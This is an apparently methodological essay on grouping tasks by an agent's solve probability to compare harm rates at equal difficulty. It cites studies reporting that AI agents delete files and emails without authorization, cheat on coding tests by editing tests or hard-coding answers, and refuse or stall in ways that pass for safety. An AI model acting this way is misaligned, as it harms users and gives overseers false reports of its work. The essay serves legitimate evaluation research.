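# Estimating how often an AI agent solves each task, in order to compare harm rates at equal difficulty

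## Why harm rates are compared at equal solve probability

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and tapping buttons on a screen. Evaluators test an agent by giving it many tasks in a simulated workspace, such as fixing a bug or booking an appointment, and recording what it does. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task, from a fresh start. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may succeed in one rollout of a task and fail in another.

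While working on a task, agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. In an example from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails are promotions, so Emily loses nothing important, but she never authorized the deletion. Coding agents overstep in similar ways. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials and rewriting configuration that the user never brought up. An evaluation defines in advance which actions count as harmful or unauthorized, and the harm rate is the share of rollouts in which the agent takes one. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran 286 tasks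 under 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, and found a harm rate of 19.2%.

Agents also differ in how often they succeed. The solve probability, written p, is the chance that a given agent, in a fixed configuration, solves a given task in one rollout. It depends on both the agent and the task, so one task can have a p of 0.95 for one agent and 0.1 for another. The configuration includes the harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro passed 35.4% of its attempts in one harness and 19.6% in another.

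Difficulty can distort the comparison when an evaluator gives a strong model and a weak model the same tasks to find out whether the strong one does more harm. Those tasks are harder for the weak model, and difficulty can raise or lower a harm rate.

### Harmless because unable to act

An agent may do no harm because it lacks the skill, as when it deletes nothing because it cannot find the delete button. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built a benchmark called PhoneSafety to separate this kind of harmlessness from good judgment. Human annotators carried out realistic tasks on Android phones, in more than 130 Chinese apps. The researchers then selected 700 moments from the recordings at which the next action could cross a safety boundary. In one, the user has asked to download a song, and the screen shows a subscription page that requires payment first.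 In others, the agent should refuse a harmful instruction, deny an unnecessary permission or find the real close button on a deceptive pop-up.

The agent under test receives the instruction, the recent history, the current screen and a rule about what it may do without asking. It proposes one action, and a scoring program compares it with a safe and an unsafe reference. On the subscription page, stopping to ask the user is safe and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Any other output, such as scrolling, leaving the page or a malformed command, counts as no useful action, though it also avoids a charge to the account.

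Tang and colleagues tested eight agents on the 684 moments that the program could score, and measured ordinary phone skill on a separate set of 7,168 steps. The last column below is calculated from their counts, leaving out the moments with no useful action.

| Agent | Ordinary phone skill (%) | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | No useful action (%) | Unsafe share of relevant actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
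| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 14.3 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 12.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 68.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 62.1 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 79.8 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 33.3 |

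AutoGLM 9B has a slightly lower harm rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro (9.5% unsafe versus 10.4%), but it did nothing useful at 71.5% of the moments. It took the safe action at 19.0% of them, compared with 62.0% for Gemini. When AutoGLM took a relevant action, that action was unsafe one time in three, compared with one in seven for Gemini.

"No useful action" seems mostly to reflect inability. Across the eight agents, ordinary phone skill correlated strongly with the rate of producing any relevant action (0.906) but only weakly with the safe share of those actions (0.239). When the researchers removed the screenshot in a further test of five models on 200 moments, the average rate of no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and the unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Less capable agents can therefore look safer when judged by harm rate alone, in this case about three times as safe.

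However, the rate of no useful action depends on an agent's instructions as well as its skill. When Tang and colleagues gave Gemini a more permissive rule about acting without confirmation, its rate rose from 30.0% to 46.5%. Eight agents are also a small sample for a correlation, and the rate covers only a single next action, not a whole task.

Newer models show the same problem. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents office errands in which the danger appears only when the agent combines information from two pages. In one errand, the agent must book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Every risky task has a harmless twin in which the same booking is safe. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol did the harm in 0.2% of risky runs, but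 it completed only 24.2% of the harmless twins and kept cycling until the step limit in 93% of the risky runs. At low effort, it did the harm in 3.6% of risky runs but completed 83.6% of the twins, so few users would prefer the high-effort version despite its lower harm rate.

Twin tasks show when an agent fails to act, but not always why, because needless refusal and lack of skill can produce the same failed check (*V³AST-Bench*, 2026). An agent can also attempt the harm and fail. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), coding agents controlled a robot arm in 36 tasks with a harmful outcome, and no model refused any of them. GPT-6 Astra completed the harm in 72.2% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 94.3% at high effort. The low-effort episodes that ended without harm were therefore all failed attempts, and safety of this kind disappears as models improve. *How Brittle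 is Agent Safety?* (2025) likewise describes agents that "fail safely" on complex tasks because their planning breaks down.

### Harmful because the task is too hard

Difficulty can also raise the harm rate. When an agent's honest attempts keep failing, it has more occasions to try something else, and some of the remaining approaches are forbidden.

The clearest evidence comes from *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) pairs a standard version of each step with a hard one. Both versions have the same interface and available shortcuts, and they differ only in how much work an honest solution takes. None of the 13 models took shortcuts less often on the hard versions. Some increases were too small to be significant alone (Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.0% to 1.8%), but a pattern this consistent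 across models is hard to attribute to chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that hack rates rose with difficulty in puzzle games.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) reports a larger effect for unsafe actions in general. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of scenarios that offered a safe route to the goal, and in 26.8–40.0% of scenarios that offered none. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe route. This result is relevant to hard tasks because an agent that lacks the skill to follow a safe route is in much the same position as an agent that has none. The two kinds of task still differ, since even a perfect agent could not safely complete a task with no safe route.

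An agent can cause harm under pressure and still solve its task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. The paper's audit found 65 unsafe actions, many of them late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed resources to keep going. An evaluator who inspects only failed rollouts would miss cases like the deleted experiment.

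In any fixed set of tasks, more are hard for the weak model, so it faces this pressure more often. Koc and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Of the rollouts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, compared with about 22.6% of the rest. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model in the study, failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of all rollouts and GPT-6 Astra in 9.4%, a gap of 11.2 points. Among correct rollouts, the rates were 7.9% for Luna and 6.5% for Astra, so almost all of Luna's excess came from rollouts that got the task wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash's rate, however, was high even among correct rollouts, at 23.0% compared with 26.1% overall.

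Part of the link between wrong answers and harm comes from the scoring, because an agent can fail certain ShellBench safety criteria by leaving something out, for example by not planning around a child's school pickup. A weak model's correct rollouts also come disproportionately from tasks that it finds easy, so selecting correct rollouts is a rough substitute for comparing models at equal difficulty.

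### The evidence on capability and harm

Benchmarks from 2026 give conflicting results on whether more capable agents do less harm. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 110 ordinary workplace requests, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in any of its five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. *LPS-Bench* (2026) also finds stronger models safer, after excluding runs in which execution failed. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models hack their tests less, though all still do so to some degree.

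By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between task completion and overstepping across their 24 configurations. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), the most capable model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 on safety, below GLM-5.1's 59.5. Unsafe runs often came from capable agents doing too much, either gathering information across services or changing files they should have left alone. The robot-arm results are consistent with these findings.

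Benchmarks differ in how hard their tasks are for each model and in how they score an agent that stops, so it would be a mistake to settle this question by counting them. Li and colleagues, for instance, count an agent that stops to ask the user as safe, which suits their purpose but doesn't show whether the agent could have finished the task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an account of a joint testing exercise, reports that frequent technical failures made it difficult to assess how well safe behaviour would hold up as capabilities improve.

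Comparing two models' harm rates is most informative when the tasks are about equally difficult for both. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks. In the same harness, at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of rollouts and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. Most of the tasks were easy for both models, so difficulty can explain little of that gap.

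### Grouping tasks by solve probability

Most task sets are not easy for every model, so evaluators have to match difficulty themselves. They run each model several times on each task, estimate the solve probability p, and sort that model's tasks into *strata*, groups of tasks whose solve probabilities for that model fall in the same range. One workable division is low (p at most 0.2), middle (between 0.2 and 0.8) and high (at least 0.8). Evaluators then compare the models' harm rates within each stratum.

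Write h(p) for a model's harm rate on tasks that it solves with probability p. Its overall harm rate H is an average over the strata, weighted by the share w of its tasks in each:

$$H = w_{low}h_{low} + w_{mid}h_{mid} + w_{high}h_{high}$$

A raw comparison mixes the weights, which reflect capability, with the harm rates, which reflect conduct at a given difficulty. This can be badly misleading, as in the invented example below, where both models behave identically at equal difficulty.

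| Stratum | Harm rate, both models | Strong model's tasks | Weak model's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Middle | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| High | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| Overall harm rate | | 4.1% | 9.7% |

The weak model looks more than twice as harmful, only because more of its tasks are hard for it. Now suppose that doing the harm takes skill, so that the harm rates are 1%, 4% and 8% in the low, middle and high strata. The overall rates become 6.5% for the strong model and 3.3% for the weak one, so the strong model now looks more harmful. In both cases, comparing the models within strata correctly shows that they do not differ.

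Stratifying by solve probability removes the largest known distortion, but smaller ones remain. The strong model's low stratum contains tasks that even the strong model rarely solves, while the weak model's low stratum also contains many tasks that the strong model solves easily. The two sets may differ in how they tempt an agent to cause harm. Two agents can also fail equally often but at different points, one on the first screen and the other just before the irreversible last step.

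A more basic difficulty is that evaluators cannot observe p. They see c successes in K rollouts and have to estimate p from the observed solve rate, c/K. K is usually small. Li and colleagues made five attempts per task, Koc and colleagues made three at each setting, and Zhou and colleagues ran each task variant once per configuration. In ShellBench, 59.9% of the groups of three attempts contained at least one pass and 26.5% contained three passes, so in a third of the groups the same agent both passed and failed the same task.

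With so few rollouts, chance determines the stratum of many tasks. For example, a task with a true p of 0.7 belongs in the middle stratum, but the agent has a 53% chance of solving it four or five times in five rollouts. If it does, the evaluator will place the task in the high stratum and count any harm the agent does on it as harm on an easy task.

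## Deciding what counts as a solve and where the strata lie

Before the first rollout, evaluators choose which outcomes count as solves, what settings the agent runs under, whose difficulty defines the strata, and where one stratum ends and the next begins. Changing any of these choices can move a task to another stratum even if the agent behaves as before.

### What counts as a solve

Evaluators use the solve probability to measure how hard it is for an agent to complete a task by legitimate means. They can decide most unclear cases by referring to that purpose.

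Partial credit needs a pass mark, because p describes a yes-or-no outcome. An agent that earns half the points every time and an agent that earns full marks half the time both average 0.5, but the first never finishes the task. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in a simulated organization, with 100 tasks and 566 checks in all, and used the strictest mark, passing a run only if the agent met every check. A strict mark makes tasks with many parts look hard. An agent that meets each of ten independent checks 95% of the time will meet all ten in about 60% of rollouts.

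In CoworkerBench, 28.6% of the checks forbid something, such as offering a customer airtime before the sales manager has approved it. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed at its highest reasoning effort, it broke at least one prohibition in 54 of the 92 failed runs. An evaluator who took these pass rates as p would be calling tasks hard partly because the agent oversteps on them, and would then discover that agents overstep on hard tasks. For a harm comparison, the solve criterion should cover the work and leave conduct to the harm score. (Scoring both on the same rollout still ties them together, a problem for a later section.)

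Refusals are weak evidence of difficulty. Suppose a cautious model refuses a task in half its rollouts and solves it in the other half. Counting refusals as failures gives p = 0.5 and moves an easy task into the middle stratum, where the refused rollouts lower the model's harm rate. It is better to record refusals separately, estimate p from the rollouts in which the agent tried, and put tasks that it nearly always refuses in a separate group. If a risky task has a harmless counterpart, like the office errands of Zhou and colleagues, the counterpart's solve rate may measure difficulty better, since the agent has no good reason to refuse it.

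An evaluator can count timeouts as failures if the harm rollouts have the same time limit, but infrastructure faults are different. Barres and colleagues repeated runs that hit a fault the agent had not caused, up to three attempts in total, and excluded the 53 of 6,000 runs that never received a grade.

Grading errors are a particular problem for tasks with very low observed solve rates. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions and graded the answers by matching text. Among hard questions that a model answered consistently but "wrongly", about 30% of the failures were correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". A model can therefore have an observed solve rate of 0 on a question that it answers correctly every time. Reading a few transcripts from each task with no successes takes little time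 and can catch such errors.

### Passes obtained by cheating

Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 20% of rollouts, passes it by using an exploit in 30%, and fails in 50%. The pass rate is 0.5, so the task looks moderately difficult.

| Treatment of the exploited passes | Resulting p | Stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as solves | 0.50 | Middle |
| Discard those rollouts | 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29 | Middle |
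| Count them as failures | 0.20 | Low |

Counting exploits as failures gives the right answer if the agent cheats only when it could not have solved the task honestly. If it sometimes cheats without trying, 0.20 is too low. Discarding rollouts with exploits assumes that the agent would have succeeded honestly in them as often as in the others. Some evidence suggests that agents do cheat without trying first. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) examined 55 cheats by Claude models on coding tasks, and in 16 of them the cheat was in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test. The only way to find the honest rate for certain is to close the exploit and run the task again. If that isn't done, the best default is to count exploits as failures and report how many tasks would change stratum under the other two rules.

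Counting passes obtained by cheating as solves is the worst option for a harm comparison. If two models both solve a task honestly 20% of the time but only one also cheats, the task goes into the low stratum for the honest model and the middle stratum for the cheating one. The cheating model's low stratum therefore loses the tasks on which it cheats most, so the model looks better behaved on hard tasks than it is.

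How cheating is scored can largely determine the result. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when the cheated attempts were discarded. Discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks.

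An evaluator also cannot assume that cheating inflates every model's solve rate equally. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking on coding benchmarks generally rose with each model release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. The rate of reward hacking also depends on how many ways to cheat each task leaves open.

### Fixing the configuration

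The probability of a solve depends on the task, the model and the budget. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses to each of a set of mathematics problems and sorted the problems into never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. When they replaced GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b and kept everything else the same, 32.3% of 15,470 problems changed group.

Some of that movement is chance, because a second set of eight responses from the same model can put a problem in a different group. The researchers had also removed the problems that GPT-5-nano always solved. The stronger model would presumably have solved many of those too, so the share that changed groups would probably be smaller in an unfiltered set.

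The response limit also affected how many problems counted as never solved. With gpt-oss-120b, raising the limit from 16K to 64K tokens (words or pieces of words) cut the share from 33.1% to 10.6%. The model could solve many of the "hard" problems but had no room to finish. As Lu and colleagues point out, a truncated answer shows only that the model produced no complete solution within the limit.

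Reasoning effort can have a similar effect on agents. The table shows five of the 20 configurations that Barres and colleagues ran three times on each task. The last three columns cover only tasks with three graded runs.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Single-run pass rate (%) | Solved 3 of 3 (%) | Solved 1 or 2 of 3 (%) | Solved 0 of 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 68.2 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
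| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 57.3 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 47.0 | 24.0 | 47.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 20.2 | 7.3 | 30.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 | Low | 13.8 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 74.7 |

Going from low to maximum effort more than halved the share of tasks that Opus 5.5 never solved, but it raised Muse Wonder's pass rate by only 1.7 points. There is therefore no standard correction for when two sets of rollouts used different settings. The evaluator has to fix the model version, effort, harness, system prompt, tools, and every limit on time, tokens and submissions. The rollouts that measure harm then need the same settings as the rollouts that estimate p.

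A pilot can show whether the limits are too tight. Barres and colleagues began with a one-hour limit for three of their configurations, then allowed two hours on every task where a run had hit the limit without passing. In a harm comparison, those tasks would need the two-hour limit in the harm rollouts too.

### Each model's own difficulty, or one shared scale

The strata described so far use each model's own solve probabilities. The alternative is to give each task a single difficulty rating for all models. Mehta did this by averaging correctness over the four models and splitting the averages at 0.40 and 0.80, which gave 132 easy questions, 32 medium and 36 hard.

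With a shared scale, each stratum contains the same tasks for every model, so every model has the same opportunities for harm. The ratings are also less noisy, since each of Mehta's is based on 40 runs. But a shared rating may not match any model's solve rate. If three models always answer a question correctly and the fourth never does, the average is 0.75 and the question counts as medium, although it is easy for three models and hard for the fourth. Weaker models also tend to have lower solve probabilities within every shared stratum, so some of the distortion that stratifying was supposed to remove remains.

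Own-model strata have the opposite weakness, because they equalize difficulty but not the tasks. If the weak model's hard tasks mostly involve editing files and the strong model's mostly involve negotiating with customers, a gap in harm rates may reflect differences in what each set of tasks gave the model a chance to damage.

How much the choice matters depends on how far models agree about which tasks are hard. In CoworkerBench, they agreed surprisingly little. Barres and colleagues divided the variation in pass rates across eleven models and 100 tasks as follows:

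| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Pairing of model and task | 36.5 |
| Difficulty of the task for all models | 24.2 |
| Run-to-run noise | 21.0 |
| Overall strength of the model | 18.3 |

The largest share of the variation comes from particular models being good or bad at particular tasks. Excluding noise and overall strength leaves 60.7 points of variation between tasks for a single model. Shared difficulty accounts for 24.2 of those points, or 40%, so even a perfectly measured shared scale would miss more than half of what makes a task hard for a given model. Similarly, the correlation between two models' pass rates averaged 0.37 after correction for noise, where 1 would mean that the same tasks were hard for all models.

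Other benchmarks may show more agreement. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which removed tasks that were easy for all the models. The pass rule also mixes conduct with difficulty.

Own-model strata, which group tasks by each model's own solve rate, are the better starting point for testing whether a strong model does less harm than a weak one under equal pressure. The evaluator can then check whether the tasks in each stratum offer similar opportunities for harm, for instance by counting how many involve deletion, payment or confidential information.

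A stricter check keeps only the tasks that fall in the same stratum for both models, which equalizes tasks and difficulty at once. It shrinks the sample most when the models differ greatly in strength, which is also when the check is most needed. Based on the table of configurations above, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and Kimi K3.1 at low effort can share a stratum on at most 41% of tasks (5.1 + 20.2 + 16.0). For GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the maximum is 86%.

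### How many strata, and where to cut

Narrow strata hold difficulty more nearly constant, while wide ones can create false gaps between models, as explained in a later section. But each extra stratum leaves fewer tasks in the others. The shortage is worst for tasks that a strong model never solves and tasks that a weak model always solves. In CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort had 15 tasks that it never solved, and Kimi K3.1 at low effort had five that it always solved. Five tasks are too few to compare harm rates that differ by a few percentage points.

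The number of rollouts also limits where a cut can fall. With K = 3 rollouts, the observed solve rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so cuts at 0.2 and 0.8 separate tasks solved in none, some or all of the rollouts. With the same cuts and K = 5, one success gives a rate of exactly 0.2, which puts the task in the low stratum, whereas one success in three puts it in the middle stratum.

The cuts between strata should be fixed values of p, the same for every model. Cutting each model's tasks into thirds would fill the strata equally, but the models would no longer be compared at equal difficulty. Kimi's hardest third would consist entirely of tasks that it never solved, while more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would be tasks that it sometimes solved. The evaluator should choose the cuts before looking at any harm data, because otherwise it is too easy to settle on cuts that produce a gap in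 harm rates.

There is a good case for putting tasks with no successes in their own stratum. An agent with no workable honest route may behave differently from one that sometimes succeeds, and broken tasks and grading errors also concentrate in this group. Tasks that the agent always solves are useful because harm on them is hard to attribute to difficulty.

These labels describe only the observed rollouts, though, not the limits of what the agent can solve. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts and sampled the same model on them again. It solved 9.5% of them at least once, so such a group should be labeled "never solved in eight rollouts."

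### Tasks made impossible

Evaluators don't need to estimate p for a task they have made impossible to complete honestly, because p is then 0 for every model.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) modifies two coding benchmarks that use automatic tests to check the agent's code, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects). A language model altered the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass is cheating. Agents cheated by, for example, editing the tests or writing code that recognizes the test input and returns the wrong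 answer the test expects.

Each version has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

This design makes models much easier to compare. All of them face the same tasks at the same solve probability, so evaluators don't have to choose between strata based on each model's own solve rates and a shared scale, and noisy estimates can't put tasks in the wrong stratum.

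However, the results depend heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, which instructed it to stop and explain any flawed test. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks, so a change of wording can greatly change the harm rate without significantly changing p. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and call for a human cut its cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

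Newer models vary just as widely. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, Ghosh measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Sonnet cheated only on the one-off tasks, at a rate of 43%. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks of a similar kind, each with four correct tests and one wrong one. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated on them, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

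Sonnet's rates of 43% and 0% come from different tasks and different prompts, and neither study shows which caused the difference. Ozer and Nti's original instructions asked for code that followed the specification, but also said that acceptance depended on passing every test. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the 280 further episodes involved cheating. Some of what these benchmarks count as cheating may therefore be a model's guess about which of two contradictory demands matters more to the user.

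Altered tests can also be faulty. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the original bug fix or an empty one still passed. They ran no such check on LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions. If an honest solution can pass an altered task, the benchmark counts that solution as a cheat, and the model looks less honest than it is.

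Impossible tasks are all equally hard to solve honestly, but some are harder to cheat on than others. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat. A weak model may therefore score well only because its attempts to cheat fail, just as an agent can seem safe only because it cannot find the delete button.

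If a task is impossible because its tests contradict the specification, the agent should report the problem, but if the task is only very hard, it may be right to keep trying. So the cheating rate on impossible tasks may differ from h(p) for ordinary tasks with p close to 0.

Above all, these tasks provide no evidence about the rest of the scale, where there is plenty of misconduct to measure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and every model took some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, in 76.1% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 coding tasks. More models tended to attempt cheating on the tasks with the most variable scores, which lie at the edge of what the models can do. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, cheating is most widespread in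 the middle of the scale, where evaluators cannot set p by construction and must estimate it from rollouts.

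## How many rollouts put tasks in the right stratum

The closer a task's solve probability is to the edge of a stratum, the more rollouts the task needs. The number needed for a whole task set depends on how many tasks are close to an edge, which evaluators can estimate from a small pilot.

### A single task

Suppose the rollouts of a task are independent and its solve probability p stays the same throughout. The number of successes c in K rollouts then follows a binomial distribution:

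$$P(c) = \binom{K}{c}\,p^{c}(1-p)^{K-c}$$

The observed solve rate c/K equals p on average, and its standard error is √(p(1−p)/K). For a task with p = 0.3, the standard error is 0.20 with five rollouts, 0.14 with 10, 0.10 with 20 and 0.06 with 50. This solve rate is 0.1 from the edge of the low stratum, so with fewer than about 20 rollouts the standard error is larger than that distance.

The table gives the chance that a task lands in the low stratum, meaning that its observed solve rate is at most 0.2.

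| True p | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 74% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 53% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 53% | 38% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 34% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 19% | 5% | 0.6% | <0.1% |

With five rollouts, a task with p = 0.3 is more likely than not to end up in the wrong stratum. By symmetry, the same is true at the high end for a task with p = 0.7.

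More rollouts do not always help, because successes come in whole numbers. A task can succeed twice in ten rollouts and still be in the low stratum, but only once in nine (2/9 is 0.22). Going from nine rollouts to ten raises the chance of misclassifying a task with p = 0.3 from 20% to 38%, and lowers it for a task with p = 0.15 from 40% to 18%. With edges at 0.2 and 0.8, it is simplest to make the number of rollouts, K, a multiple of five, so that each edge corresponds to a whole number of successes.

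### Intervals, and tasks with no successes

Each observed solve rate needs an interval to show how uncertain it is. The textbook interval, c/K plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and five rollouts of one task are a far smaller sample. With no successes, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that p is 0.

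The Wilson interval works much better. Writing p̂ for c/K and z for 1.96, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2K} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K}+\dfrac{z^2}{4K^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{K}}$$

For an observed rate of 0.2, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.62 with five rollouts, from 0.06 to 0.51 with 10, from 0.08 to 0.42 with 20 and from 0.11 to 0.33 with 50. Exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals cover the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they are wider. For one success in five rollouts, the exact interval runs from 0.01 to 0.72.

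An agent that fails a task in every rollout may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is p, it fails K rollouts in a row with probability (1−p)^K, so an agent that solves a task one time in ten fails all eight rollouts 43% of the time. After K failures, the upper 95% bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or about 3/K when K is large. The exact bound is 0.45 for five rollouts, 0.31 for eight, 0.14 for 20 and 0.06 for 50.

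The upper bound on a task's solve rate falls below 0.2 after 14 failures in a row, or after 22 rollouts if one of them succeeds. With five or eight rollouts, an evaluator can still place an unsolved task in the low stratum as a best guess, but can't rule out the middle stratum.

### Tasks near an edge

No fixed number of rollouts is enough to put every task in the right stratum. If a task's true solve rate p lies a distance Δ from the edge of a stratum, the chance that the observed rate over K rollouts falls on the wrong side of that edge is at most exp(−2KΔ²). The number of rollouts that guarantees a given error rate grows as 1/Δ², so halving the distance quadruples the number needed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Easier to Judge than to Find* when they sorted classification questions into four difficulty levels by how often a model answered each one correctly with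 randomly chosen examples in its prompt.

That bound is conservative. For the edge at 0.2, a direct calculation shows that keeping the chance of putting a task in the wrong stratum to 5% takes roughly 65 rollouts if p = 0.3, 220 if p = 0.25 and 4,600 if p = 0.21. A task at exactly 0.2 has about a 50% chance of being placed on either side of the edge, however many rollouts the evaluator runs.

Wang and colleagues chose 20 trials per question and accepted that labels near a threshold are inherently ambiguous. This is reasonable for harm comparisons too, because tasks with p = 0.19 and p = 0.21 are almost equally hard, so confusing them does little damage. Putting a task with p = 0.4 in the low stratum is a more serious error, but it becomes rare at about 20 rollouts.

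### How well a whole set of labels reproduces

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough test of how many rollouts a difficulty label needs. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems with automatically checked answers. Researchers in this field often sort problems by the model's solve rate, usually estimated from a few attempts per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives eight and 16 as typical numbers of attempts.

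Chakma and colleagues called a mathematics problem hard if a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a solve probability of at most 0.1 on it. They asked how similar two lists of hard problems would be if they labeled each of 1,023 problems twice from separate rollouts. They measured similarity with *Jaccard agreement*, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 problems share 80, the agreement is 80/120, or 0.67.

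Let q(p) be the binomial probability that a problem with solve probability p gets the label "hard" in K rollouts. Two independent labelings both include it with probability q², and at least one includes it with probability 2q − q². Averaging over F, the distribution of p in the problem set, gives the predicted agreement:

$$J_K=\frac{\int q(p)^2\,dF(p)}{\int \left[2q(p)-q(p)^2\right]dF(p)}$$

Observed solve rates are a poor substitute for F because chance spreads them more widely than the true probabilities. Chakma and colleagues estimated F from 128 rollouts per problem using the Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator, which finds the distribution of p most likely to have produced the observed counts. The last column below, calculated from their figures, converts agreement into the share of one list that also appears on another list of the same size.

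| Rollouts per problem | Predicted agreement | Share of one list found on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84% |
| About 40 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 | 95% |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 | 97% |

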